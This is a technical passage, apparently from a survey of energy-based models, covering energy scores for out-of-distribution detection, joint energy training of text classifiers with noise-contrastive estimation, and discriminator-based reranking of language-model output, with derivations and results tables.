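Without an attack, both models ranked the three correctly. Under attack, ordinary CLIP ranked noise above the good edits, while CLIP-JEM kept the right order, though its margin between edited and unedited photographs shrank to less than 0.01. Ordinary CLIP's scores for good images also rose when Ganz and Elad blended in a moderate amount of noise, whereas CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased. They attribute this fall to the energy loss, which had trained CLIP-JEM to give unrealistic images a high energy even when they matched the caption.

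## Energy scores from an ordinary classifier: detecting unfamiliar inputs

JEM training adds a density term so that the marginal energy reflects how common an input is. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, left that term out and used image classifiers trained only with cross-entropy. They computed the marginal energy from the logits and flagged images with high energy as unfamiliar. This task, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is useful because a classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, including images unlike anything in its training data.

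The score requires no retraining. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 against SVHN and 0.87 against CIFAR-100, well above what JEM's density achieved on both. This is puzzling because cross-entropy doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

### Softmax confidence and marginal energy

The standard baseline for OOD detection is the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability. Write f_max(x) for the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax for that class gives

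log max_k p(k|x) = f_max(x) - log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = f_max(x) + E(x)

Familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel when added. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN. The classifier's confidence is 1.00 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, but their energies are -11.19 and -7.11. By the identity, their top logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so adding each top logit to its energy removes the difference of about four units between the images.

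When confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the energy is almost equal to the negative of the largest logit. So among confidently classified inputs, ranking by energy is nearly the same as ranking by the largest logit.

The scores can also disagree when several classes have large logits, as could happen with a photograph of a cat beside a dog. Logits of (10, 10, 0) give a confidence of 0.50 and an energy of -10.69, while logits of (6, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.995 and an energy of -6.00. The first input is therefore more familiar than the second by energy but less familiar by confidence.

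### Results on small images

Liu and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. For the two CIFAR classifiers, the foreign images came from six sets: textures, house numbers, scenes from Places365, two versions of the LSUN scene collection, and iSUN. Their main measure, FPR95, is the share of foreign images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. The table gives averages over the six sets.

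| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 0.911 | 74.6% | 0.774 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 0.933 | 54.0% | 0.841 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 | 58.1% | 0.852 |
| Energy with fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 47.6% | 0.885 |

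ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before computing confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class. Outlier Exposure fine-tunes the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier.

On CIFAR-10, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the FPR95 by 18 points but raised the AUROC by only 0.01. When the unfamiliar images were textures or house numbers, softmax confidence had the higher AUROC. FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold, while AUROC compares the scores of every pair of a known and an unfamiliar image, so energy improved ranking much less than the drop in FPR95 suggests.

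### Fine-tuning with two margins

The fine-tuned version sets the energy level deliberately. It adds this penalty, with weight 0.1, to the cross-entropy loss:

max(0, E(x_in) - m_in)² + max(0, m_out - E(x_out))²

Here x_in is a training image and x_out is an outlier from a large collection of web images, from which Liu and colleagues had removed the CIFAR examples. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = -23 and m_out = -5. A training image with energy -20 incurs a penalty of 9, and one at -25 incurs none. An outlier at -8 also incurs a penalty of 9, and one at -2 incurs none. (The paper's main text swaps the ranges it searched for the two margins, but its appendix gives these values.)

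Fine-tuning took ten epochs, or about six minutes on one GPU. Classification error hardly changed, falling slightly on CIFAR-10 and rising from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed.

They also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference could stabilise while the energies themselves kept drifting, as expected, because adding the same constant to every energy leaves all differences unchanged. Fixed margins avoid this drift but must suit the scale of the model's energies. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, therefore sets them from the original classifier's energies on validation images.

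Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the fine-tuned energy estimates. Let r be the probability that an input x came from the known data and not from the outliers. For energies between the margins, the expected penalty is

r(E - m_in)² + (1 - r)(m_out - E)²

and it reaches its minimum at E = r·m_in + (1 - r)·m_out. An input that could equally well come from either source should get an energy of -14. The class probabilities need not change at all.

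The ideal fine-tuned energy therefore ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal two-class "known or outlier" classifier. It is no longer the negative log of a density over inputs, and its ranking depends on which outliers the developers chose. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that ranking by the true density of the known data is equivalent to ranking with an ideal classifier that separates this data from uniform noise. Such a classifier may be poor at telling one kind of photograph from another.

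### Why the energy carries information without density training

Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy lowers the energy of the true class, which dominates the marginal energy, so the marginal energy falls too. This is incomplete, because the same loss raises the energies of the other classes by an equal total amount. A short calculation shows when the conclusion holds. Suppose a small training step of size η acts directly on the logits of an input with true class k. It changes the marginal energy by

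-η (p(k|x) - Σ_j p(j|x)²)

The sum of the squared probabilities never exceeds the largest probability. The energy therefore falls whenever the true class has the highest probability and the classifier is not yet certain. The average logit does not change, and the energy falls because the logits spread apart.

The average logit also varies less in practice than the loss allows. Ignoring any bias term, each logit is the dot product of a class's weight vector and the input's feature vector, so the average logit is the dot product of the average weight vector and the features. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that the sum of the weight vectors is conserved during idealised training. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives the same result for exact arithmetic and examines how it fails in practice. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the average vector towards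 zero. With plain gradient descent, the initial weights and weight decay therefore largely determine the average logit, though Adam can still make it drift.

Averaging the identity log p(k|x) = f_k(x) + E(x) over all K classes shows what remains:

E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x) - m(x)

where m(x) is the average logit. If m(x) is close to zero, the energy is simply the average log-probability of the classes. It is lowest when the classifier gives the losing classes extremely small probabilities. Confidence hardly registers this, because it saturates near 1. In such a network, energy contains more information than the top probability but no more than the full list of probabilities. For a correct/incorrect classifier, this is the symmetric convention described earlier, under which answers that are almost certainly wrong also get a low energy.

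The score still works only if unfamiliar images produce less extreme logits than known ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) offers an explanation based on the length, or norm, of the feature vector. In its experiment with a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the features of test images from known and unknown classes started with similar norms, but the norms for known classes grew much more during training. Longer features scale up the logits, which lowers the loss when the true class has the highest logit. Doubling the logits (1, -1) to (2, -2) raises confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowers the energy from -1.13 to -2.02. Doubling them again adds less than 0.02 to the confidence but lowers the energy to -4.00.

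*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar account, but notes that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can also activate a network strongly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a more direct counterexample, in which unfamiliar natural images, such as those in the NINCO test set, tended to have larger feature norms than the known images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Unfamiliar inputs therefore tend to have short features in some networks and datasets, but no theorem guarantees this.

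### Larger classifiers and harder tests

Recent benchmarks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, do not support a general preference for energy scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) tested six classifiers on six foreign datasets, and *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested four classifiers on five. The table gives average AUROC for each. Its two halves use different test sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

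| Source | Classifier | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shijo and colleagues | ResNet-50d | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.739 |
| | MobileNetV3 | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| | EfficientNetV2 | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.760 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.814 |
| | Swin | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.822 |
| | Eva | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.869 |
| Gursoy and Mansard | ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.827 |
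| | RegNet | 0.871 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| | Swin-T | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.773 |

Energy does better than confidence on only three of the ten classifiers, all of them convolutional networks, while confidence does better on all five transformers. The choice of measure matters again, because energy had the better FPR95 on four of Shijo and colleagues' six models. They attribute the differences to the smaller logits. Large runner-up logits make an input look less familiar when scored by confidence and more familiar when scored by energy, and which is correct varies from model to model.

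Gursoy and Mansard also tested images altered by ten kinds of attack on the classifier. Energy's average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across the four networks. Their method, which combines energy with two measures of how stable the prediction is, scored 0.62 to 0.72.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no choice of logit score can fix the underlying problem. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may have some of those features. *CORE* (2026) makes the point geometrically, arguing that logits reflect only the part of the feature vector that the last layer uses. *COSTARR* (2025) describes a related "familiarity hypothesis", that logit scores reject an input when it lacks familiar features but do not detect new ones.

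Across 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that logit scores, including energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a different dataset for the same task, its FPR95 was above the 95% that random scores would give.

Even a perfect density would not solve the problem, as one of their examples shows. Suppose known values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The value 1 is equally likely under both, while -2 is about 400 times as likely under the known distribution as under the foreign one. Yet the known density is higher at 1 than at -2, so ranking by density treats 1 as the more familiar value. The best ranking uses the ratio of the two densities, which margin fine-tuning also approximates for its chosen outliers.

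### Adapting conformal prediction sets

Energy can also adjust how cautious a classifier's answer is. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It scores every possible label, with higher scores for less plausible ones. It then uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that about 95% of the true labels score below. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores below this threshold.

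Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply all the scores for an input by

G(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(-βE(x)))

where β is a positive constant. When the energy is far below zero, G(x) is close to -E(x). Multiplying the scores by G(x) is equivalent to dividing the threshold by it, so familiar inputs get a stricter threshold and smaller sets. The coverage guarantee survives because the held-out examples go through the same scaling. It doesn't require the energy to measure density, so a poor energy may make the sets larger but not invalid.

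They tested the four standard scores APS, RAPS, SAPS and, in an appendix, LAC. On CIFAR-100 with 95% coverage, using energy reduced the average set size from 6.91 to 6.49 labels for APS, from 8.17 to 6.18 for RAPS and from 7.47 to 5.94 for SAPS. With 90% coverage, the set sizes hardly changed, and on ImageNet the APS sets grew slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66 labels.

The guarantee no longer applies to unfamiliar images, but a large set serves as a warning. For Places365 scenes with the 90% threshold, using energy increased the average APS set from 6.2 to 86.8 of the 100 labels. RAPS sets grew only from 3.7 to 5.5 labels, and SAPS sets from 3.8 to 5.6. This is probably because an APS score is a cumulative probability and cannot exceed 1, so a threshold above 1 admits every label. RAPS and SAPS penalize low-ranked labels, which keeps most of those labels out.

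Akhavan Attar and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on unbalanced data give lower energy to test images from the more common classes. This helps conformal prediction, because images from rare classes get larger prediction sets. Ranking inputs by energy would therefore favour the kinds that were common in training.

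## Joint energy training for text classifiers

During training, the original JEM draws samples from the model by adjusting pixels in small steps towards lower energy. Text can't be adjusted this way because a sentence is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the energy with noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) instead of sampling from the model. In NCE, the model learns to distinguish real text from text written by another model.

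### Why Langevin steps fail on text

A language network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the energy has a gradient with respect to these vectors. But a Langevin step almost always lands on a vector that belongs to no token. Of the earlier text samplers, COLD allows the vectors to take any value, while MuCoLa moves them to the nearest token's embedding after a step. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither method samples from its intended distribution. In a toy model with two tokens, MuCoLa came close to that distribution for some step sizes, while COLD stayed far off. The paper's own samplers propose only real tokens and accept or reject each proposal so that the long-run distribution is correct. They generally produced more fluent text.

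Gibbs sampling avoids gradients by redrawing one token at a time, given all the others. Each redraw requires computing the energy of the sentence with every possible token in that position. The model in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, so redrawing a single token would have taken 50,096 passes through a large network. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) describes the search for good negative examples in text as a combinatorial optimisation problem.

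JEM's first author, Grathwohl, and colleagues including Swersky later reduced the computation needed for sampling in *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021). They used the gradient only to guess which token replacements would lower the energy, then tested the chosen replacement exactly. As a proof of concept, they trained a small energy-based model on sentences of up to 20 words with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Its test log-likelihood was -77.16, compared with -74.0 for a simple language model and -100.05 for a model based only on word frequencies. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) extended the method to change many positions with one gradient computation. Sampling from a text energy is possible, but it was not a practical part of training a large classifier in 2021. In 2024, Ou still listed the lack of efficient training methods as the main limit on energy-based models.

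### Noise-contrastive estimation

NCE turns density estimation into a two-class problem. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Take real texts from the data distribution p_D and mix in ν noise texts for each real one, drawn from a known distribution p_N. The probability that a text x from the mixture is real is then

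p_D(x) / (p_D(x) + ν p_N(x))

Nobody knows p_D, so put the model's unnormalised density exp(-E(x)) in its place and call the result h(x):

h(x) = exp(-E(x)) / (exp(-E(x)) + ν p_N(x))

The NCE loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of this real-or-noise classifier. With angle brackets for averages, x for real texts and x' for noise texts, it is

L = -⟨log h(x)⟩ - ν ⟨log(1 - h(x'))⟩

A text x occurs with probability p_D(x) as a real text and p_N(x) as a noise text, so it contributes -p_D(x) log h - ν p_N(x) log(1 - h) to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the minimiser, h = p_D(x) / (p_D(x) + ν p_N(x)). The model's h(x) equals this only if exp(-E(x)) = p_D(x).

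At the optimum of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), exp(-E(x)) sums to one over all texts, even though the loss has no explicit normalization constraint. Maximum likelihood can't be used without the partition function, because a model could increase the likelihood indefinitely by lowering every energy. NCE prevents this because lowering every energy also makes the model more likely to classify noise texts as real. NCE also requires a noise distribution that gives some probability to every text the data can contain.

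Dai and Du also describe ranking NCE, which trains the model to pick out one real example from among several noise examples. Any constant added to the energy cancels, so the model learns the energy without learning its normaliser.

### Cancelling the noise probabilities

Applied directly, the loss has a numerical problem. If a language model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 1/50, the sentence has a probability of about 10^-34. The network would have to learn to output an energy near 78 for this sentence just to match the noise model. He and colleagues followed Deng and colleagues in making the network learn only the difference from the noise model. They defined

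E(x) = Ê(x) - log p_N(x)

where the network outputs Ê(x). Then exp(-E(x)) = p_N(x) exp(-Ê(x)), and p_N(x) divides out of h:

h(x) = p_N(x) exp(-Ê(x)) / (p_N(x) exp(-Ê(x)) + ν p_N(x)) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(Ê(x)))

The loss becomes

L = ⟨log(1 + ν exp(Ê(x)))⟩ + ν ⟨log(1 + exp(-Ê(x'))/ν)⟩

Training now requires noise texts but not their probabilities. The full loss adds this to the usual cross-entropy on the labels.

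Because of the cancellation, the network's energy at the optimum is Ê(x) = log p_N(x) - log p_D(x), which is low for texts that are more common in the data than in the noise. A rare sentence can therefore have a low Ê if the noise model almost never generates it. Ranking texts by probability would require subtracting log p_N(x) from Ê(x). The construction is close to the one by Xie and colleagues, in which the class scores modify a reference distribution, but it uses a language model in place of white noise.

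If Ê is the classifier's marginal energy, NCE also constrains the constant that can be added to all of a text's logits without changing the cross-entropy. Candidate A from the first section, with logits 3 and 1, has a marginal energy of -3.13. With eight noise texts per real one, its h is 0.74. Adding 4 to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises h to 0.99, which changes the NCE loss.

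### Three energies on one encoder

He and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder from 2019 that turns a text into a vector. A small classifier on top turns the vector into logits. They compared three definitions of Ê:

| Name in the paper | Definition of Ê(x) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | a single learned number | a separate output layer on the encoder |
| Hidden | -log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) | the classifier's logits, as in JEM |
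| Sharp-hidden | -max_k f_k(x) | the classifier's largest logit |

The third energy is the joint energy of the text and its predicted label. He et al. introduced it because the marginal energy combines all the logits without regard to which label the classifier predicts.

The energy definitions affect the classifier differently. When NCE raises the marginal energy of a noise text, it lowers each logit in proportion to its class probability, so the largest logit falls the most. A unit step changes logits of (3, 1) to about (2.12, 0.88) and reduces the confidence from 0.88 to 0.78. With the sharp-hidden energy, the whole step is applied to the largest logit, giving (2, 1) and a confidence of 0.73. For real texts, NCE raises the logits instead, by smaller amounts as the model becomes sure that the texts are real. The scalar energy can influence the logits only through the shared encoder.

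### Making the noise harder to spot

The noise came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. At first, He and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task's training texts and let it generate text freely. The energy model could easily tell the generated sentences from real ones, which made training ineffective. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had warned that if the noise is too different from the data, the classifier can separate the two without learning much about the data's structure.

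He and colleagues therefore generated noise from real sentences. They masked each token of a training sentence with probability 0.4 and fine-tuned GPT-2 to reconstruct the full sentence. To produce noise, they masked a sentence in the same way and had GPT-2 complete it, sampling each token from its 20 most likely choices. For example, when the last word of the film review "absolutely and completely ridiculous" was masked, GPT-2 produced "absolutely and completely hilarious". They used GPT-2 rather than RoBERTa itself to fill the gaps because RoBERTa would choose the missing words independently of each other. Most experiments used eight noise texts per real text. Using sixteen improved results little, and in some cases a single noise text worked slightly better.

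The second sentence in that example is grammatical and a plausible review. An energy trained on such pairs learns fine differences between real sentences and close rewrites, which may suit a classifier. Deng and colleagues wanted to generate text, and they rejected local changes to real text as a source of negatives because their model would have to score passages written from scratch at test time. The same objection applies to using He and colleagues' energies for reranking. Adding back the noise probability would also be hard, since the probability of a rewrite depends on every training sentence and masking pattern that could have produced it.

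### Results on GLUE

He and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. One task, MNLI, has two test sets, so there are nine test sets in all. Because GLUE's official test labels are not public, they used half of each development set for testing and kept the other half for methods that need labelled held-out data. The table gives averages over the nine test sets. Performance is accuracy on every task except CoLA, where it is a correlation coefficient.

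| Method | Uses held-out labels | Performance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 0.802 | 0.102 |
| PosCal | no | 0.810 | 0.092 |
| Scalar energy | no | 0.801 | 0.073 |
| Hidden energy | no | 0.807 | 0.063 |
| Sharp-hidden energy | no | 0.815 | 0.069 |
| Temperature scaling | yes | 0.802 | 0.072 |
| Scaling-binning | yes | 0.802 | 0.052 |

PosCal adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, and scaling-binning fits a correction to the probabilities and then averages it within bins. When fitted to the training set instead of held-out data, temperature scaling and scaling-binning both had an average ECE of 0.096. Energy training thus gave much better calibration than the alternatives that use only training data, with little or no loss of accuracy. Longer ordinary fine-tuning made calibration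 worse, so it does not explain the gain.

The averages depend heavily on RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, the hidden energy cut the ECE from 0.279 to 0.148, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.235. On the other eight test sets, the average ECE was 0.053 with the hidden energy and 0.052 with temperature scaling, so the hidden energy's apparent advantage comes entirely from RTE. However, temperature scaling needed labelled data that energy training did not.

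The scalar energy does not treat the logits as energies, yet it reduced ECE about three-quarters as much as the hidden energy did. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from training the shared encoder to recognise rewritten text, and a smaller part from tying the energy to the logits.

### Does high energy make the classifier cautious?

He et al. expected that a classifier which also models p(x) would be less confident about unusual inputs. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they found that with the hidden and sharp-hidden energies, the classifier spread its probability more evenly over the two labels as a text's energy increased. One sarcastic reviewer wrote that viewers "won't need a magic watch to stop time". The ordinary classifier labelled this review positive with 99.4% confidence. The classifier with sharp-hidden training made the same mistake, but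 with only 65.5% confidence. It remained 99.8% confident about a plainly negative review with a lower energy.

This trend did not appear on every dataset. One exception was QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Calibration still improved on QNLI, with all three energy functions reducing the ECE from 0.043 to 0.016. Calibration can therefore improve without greater caution on high-energy texts, so such caution can't be the general explanation of the results. For ranking, this means that a text's energy is not a reliable indicator of whether the classifier's label for it is right.

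### Real texts as negatives

Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Triple-Hybrid Energy-based Model Makes Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, objected that He and colleagues' method requires a separately fine-tuned GPT-2 for every dataset and that its results depend on the quality and number of the fake texts. Their alternative uses no fake texts. They approximate the partition function by a sum over other training texts x_i:

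log p(x) ≈ log [ Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_i Σ_k exp(f_k(x_i)) ]

A memory bank stores the logits of up to 65,536 earlier texts, so the sum takes almost no computation. Adding this term to cross-entropy gives JEM(CL), where CL stands for contrastive learning. The table compares it with the earlier results.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | NCE, hidden energy | JEM(CL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
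| SST-2, ECE | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| QNLI, ECE | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| QQP, ECE | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| RTE, ECE | 0.279 | 0.148 | 0.073 |
| Average ECE, nine test sets | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

JEM(CL) had the better average but was better calibrated on only five of the nine sets. The two papers also define ECE differently. He and colleagues use the probability given to every label, while Xu and Zhang's formula uses only the predicted label's probability, so small differences between the papers' results may mean nothing.

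Their formula is highest when the classifier gives every real text the same marginal energy, however common or rare the text is, so it doesn't estimate density, although it looks as if it does. If g(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) is 1, 1 and 4 for three training texts, the average of log(g(x)/Σ_i g(x_i)) is -1.33. If all three values are equal, the average is -log 3, or -1.10, which is the highest value possible. Equal values also give the highest average for any other number of texts, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The term therefore works more like the z-loss described earlier than like JEM's density term. It improved calibration at least as much as NCE did, which is further evidence that good calibration doesn't require a good density.

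Xu and Zhang's main model, THEM, adds a second term, which compares different texts under one label:

log p(x|k) ≈ log [ exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_k(x_i)) ]

Here x is a text with label k, and the x_i are training texts with any label. At the known optimum of this form of contrastive loss, exp(f_k(x)) is proportional to p(x|k)/p(x). By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(k|x)/p(k), so the logit of a class is the log of its label probability plus a constant for the class. (Xu and Zhang also divide the logits by a temperature of 0.1 in this loss, which rescales them but keeps the order.) For a correct/incorrect classifier trained to this optimum, ranking candidates by the joint energy with "correct" would give the same order as ranking by the probability of "correct", because the energy would no longer carry any information about how common a text is.

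One of their results fits this account. A model trained on the second term alone, without cross-entropy, averaged 0.808 on GLUE, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. On images, by contrast, the original JEM network lost most of its accuracy when trained without cross-entropy. THEM had an average ECE of 0.049, no better than JEM(CL).

Xu and Zhang also trained BERT, a similar encoder, on six larger sets of topics and averaged five runs for each. The ECE was 9.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 5.0% for temperature scaling and 2.6% for JEM(CL). The joint energy models came close to the best earlier method, on average, at recognising texts from other datasets, but did not beat it. Xu and Zhang scored these texts by the highest class probability, so the experiment does not test whether the energy can identify them. They acknowledge that their models cannot generate text.

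Energy discrepancy is a method for learning a density over discrete data without a sampler or a noise model. As *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* describes, it randomly replaces some categories in a real record, randomly alters the result again to get several candidates, and trains the model to give the real record lower energy than the candidates. In theory, minimizing this loss recovers the true density up to a constant. On tables, JEMs trained this way classified competitively but generated less realistic records than other joint models. Random replacement would probably work less well for sentences, since most words drawn at random from a large vocabulary produce obvious nonsense.

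### Labelling every word

The same construction works when a classifier labels each word of a sentence instead of the whole sentence. Ou describes a joint random field, which starts from a standard model that scores whole sequences of labels, such as the part of speech of each word. The scores define a joint energy for a sentence and a label sequence. Summing over all label sequences gives the marginal energy, and an efficient recursion computes this sum without listing each one.

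This model has a separate partition function for each sentence length and sets the probability of each length to its frequency in the data, so raw energies can rank two sentences of equal length. Comparing sentences of different lengths also requires the learned constants for those lengths. Training uses a form of NCE in which the noise model keeps learning to imitate the data, which is another way to stop the task from becoming too easy.

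Ou reports 27 experiments on labelling parts of speech, phrases and names, with varying amounts of labelled and unlabelled text. Joint training beat purely supervised training in 25 of them. In 23, it also beat training an energy on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning it, mostly by small margins and with one run each.

Ou also describes a direct test of ranking, in which several language models rescored a speech recogniser's 1,000 best guesses for each recording. The joint random field, trained with part-of-speech labels, gave the lowest word error rate, ahead of a similar energy-based model trained without the labels. In this test, lower energy did indicate better text. The task suited ranking by energy because the guesses were all attempts to transcribe the same recording, and a more probable sentence is more likely to be what the speaker said.

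## Rescoring a language model's text with a trained discriminator

To improve a language model's output, Deng and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell human text from the model's own. They then used the discriminator's logit to decide which of the model's samples to keep. He and colleagues had trained their energies on real sentences with some words replaced. Deng and colleagues instead used complete machine-written continuations of a prompt, the same kind of text that the discriminator scores during reranking.

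### A language model times a correction

For a prompt q and a continuation x, the combined model is

p(x|q) = p_LM(x|q) exp(-Ê(q,x)) / Z(q)

Here p_LM is the language model, whose weights stay fixed. Ê is the residual energy, the part of the energy that the language model does not supply. It equals minus the discriminator's logit for "human". Before normalisation, each decrease of 1 in the residual energy multiplies a continuation's probability by about 2.72. The partition function Z(q) is a sum over all possible continuations. Deng and colleagues generated 40 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,096, so the sum has about 10^188 terms.

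Dai and Du point out that any energy-based model can take this form. As in the previous section, the full energy of a text is

E(x) = Ê(x) - log p_LM(x)

Treating the language model as a separate component doesn't restrict what the combined model can represent. This separation helps in practice because the discriminator only has to learn where the language model is wrong, and the language model supplies the candidates. Deng and colleagues credit Bin Wang and Zhijian Ou with using the same form and training method in 2018 to rescore speech transcripts.

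### Why the logit is a ratio of densities

Suppose half of the discriminator's training texts come from people, with distribution p_D, and half come from the language model. At the optimum of noise-contrastive estimation, derived in the previous section, the discriminator's odds that a text x is human are p_D(x) / p_LM(x). Its logit is the logarithm of these odds:

-Ê(x) = log p_D(x) - log p_LM(x)

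For example, if people write a certain continuation three times as often as the language model does, three out of every four copies of it in the training set are human. The ideal discriminator gives the continuation a 0.75 probability of being human, which corresponds to a logit of log 3 ≈ 1.10 and a residual energy Ê of -1.10. Multiplying the language model's probability by exp(-Ê) = 3 gives the human probability. With an ideal discriminator, p_LM(x) exp(-Ê(x)) equals p_D(x) for every text, so Z is 1. Real discriminators fall short of this optimum, so Z still needs to be estimated.

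Using ν machine texts for each human one would lower every logit by log ν, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The logit of any ideal two-class classifier equals the log-ratio of the two classes' densities, up to a constant. Here the language model can compute one of the densities, and multiplying it by the ratio gives the other. When a classifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones, both densities are usually unknown, so the logit gives only their ratio.

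### Top-k joint sampling

To generate text from the combined model, Deng and colleagues sample from the language model and then resample:

1. Draw n continuations from the language model, choosing each token from its k most probable options.
2. Compute the residual energy of each continuation.
3. Keep one continuation at random, choosing continuation i with probability exp(-Ê_i) / Σ_j exp(-Ê_j).

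Three samples with energies 1, 2 and 4 have weights exp(-Ê) of 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 0.522. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding the same number to all three energies would not change these probabilities.

Choosing a continuation at random preserves the variety of the text, whereas a reranker would always keep the top-ranked sample. Without the top-k limit, the distribution of the kept continuation converges to that of the combined model as the number of samples, n, goes to infinity.

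Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations for each one they kept in their human evaluation. They call this method "very efficient", though it discards almost all the text it generates. It does take much less computation than their other method, which estimates the energy of possible continuations before choosing each token.

### When the language model's probability must be added

The weights in step 3 contain only the residual energy, even though the combined model also includes p_LM. This works because the language model has already affected the list, as its more probable texts appear more often. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* gives the general rule, which is to divide the target probability by the probability of proposing the text, as the 2026 paper does for sequences built token by token. For candidates from a proposal distribution r, the weight is

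w(x) = p_LM(x) exp(-Ê(x)) / r(x)

If r is the language model itself, p_LM cancels and leaves exp(-Ê(x)).

Suppose the language model gives text A a probability of 0.010 and text B a probability of 0.001, with residual energies of 0 and -1. These energies give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2.72, so the combined model makes A 10/2.72, or 3.7, times as probable as B. If a sample contains ten copies of A and one of B, resampling by weight picks A with probability 10/12.72, or 0.79, which agrees with the ratio of 3.7. If the sample contains each text only once, resampling favours B by 2.72 to 1.

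A beam-search list, a collection of answers from several models and a set of samples with the duplicates removed all contain each text once, so their frequencies do not reflect the language model's probabilities. Ranking such candidates by the combined model requires the score log p_LM(x) - Ê(x), which is minus the full energy. Choosing the single most probable candidate requires the same score, even among direct samples. Picking the lowest residual energy only finds the text with the highest ratio of human to machine probability, which is B in this example.

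Truncated sampling also changes r. Deng and colleagues used k = 10 for their human evaluation, so people judged texts from a truncated language model times the correction, but the perplexity results describe the untruncated model.

Leaving out p_LM can rank random text above real text. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) found in *Real or Fake?* that discriminators of this kind gave blocks of random text lower energy than real text. Replacing words in real Wikipedia text or swapping neighbouring words also lowered the average energy, while the language model's negative log-likelihood rose. Changing a few names could flip the sign of the energy.

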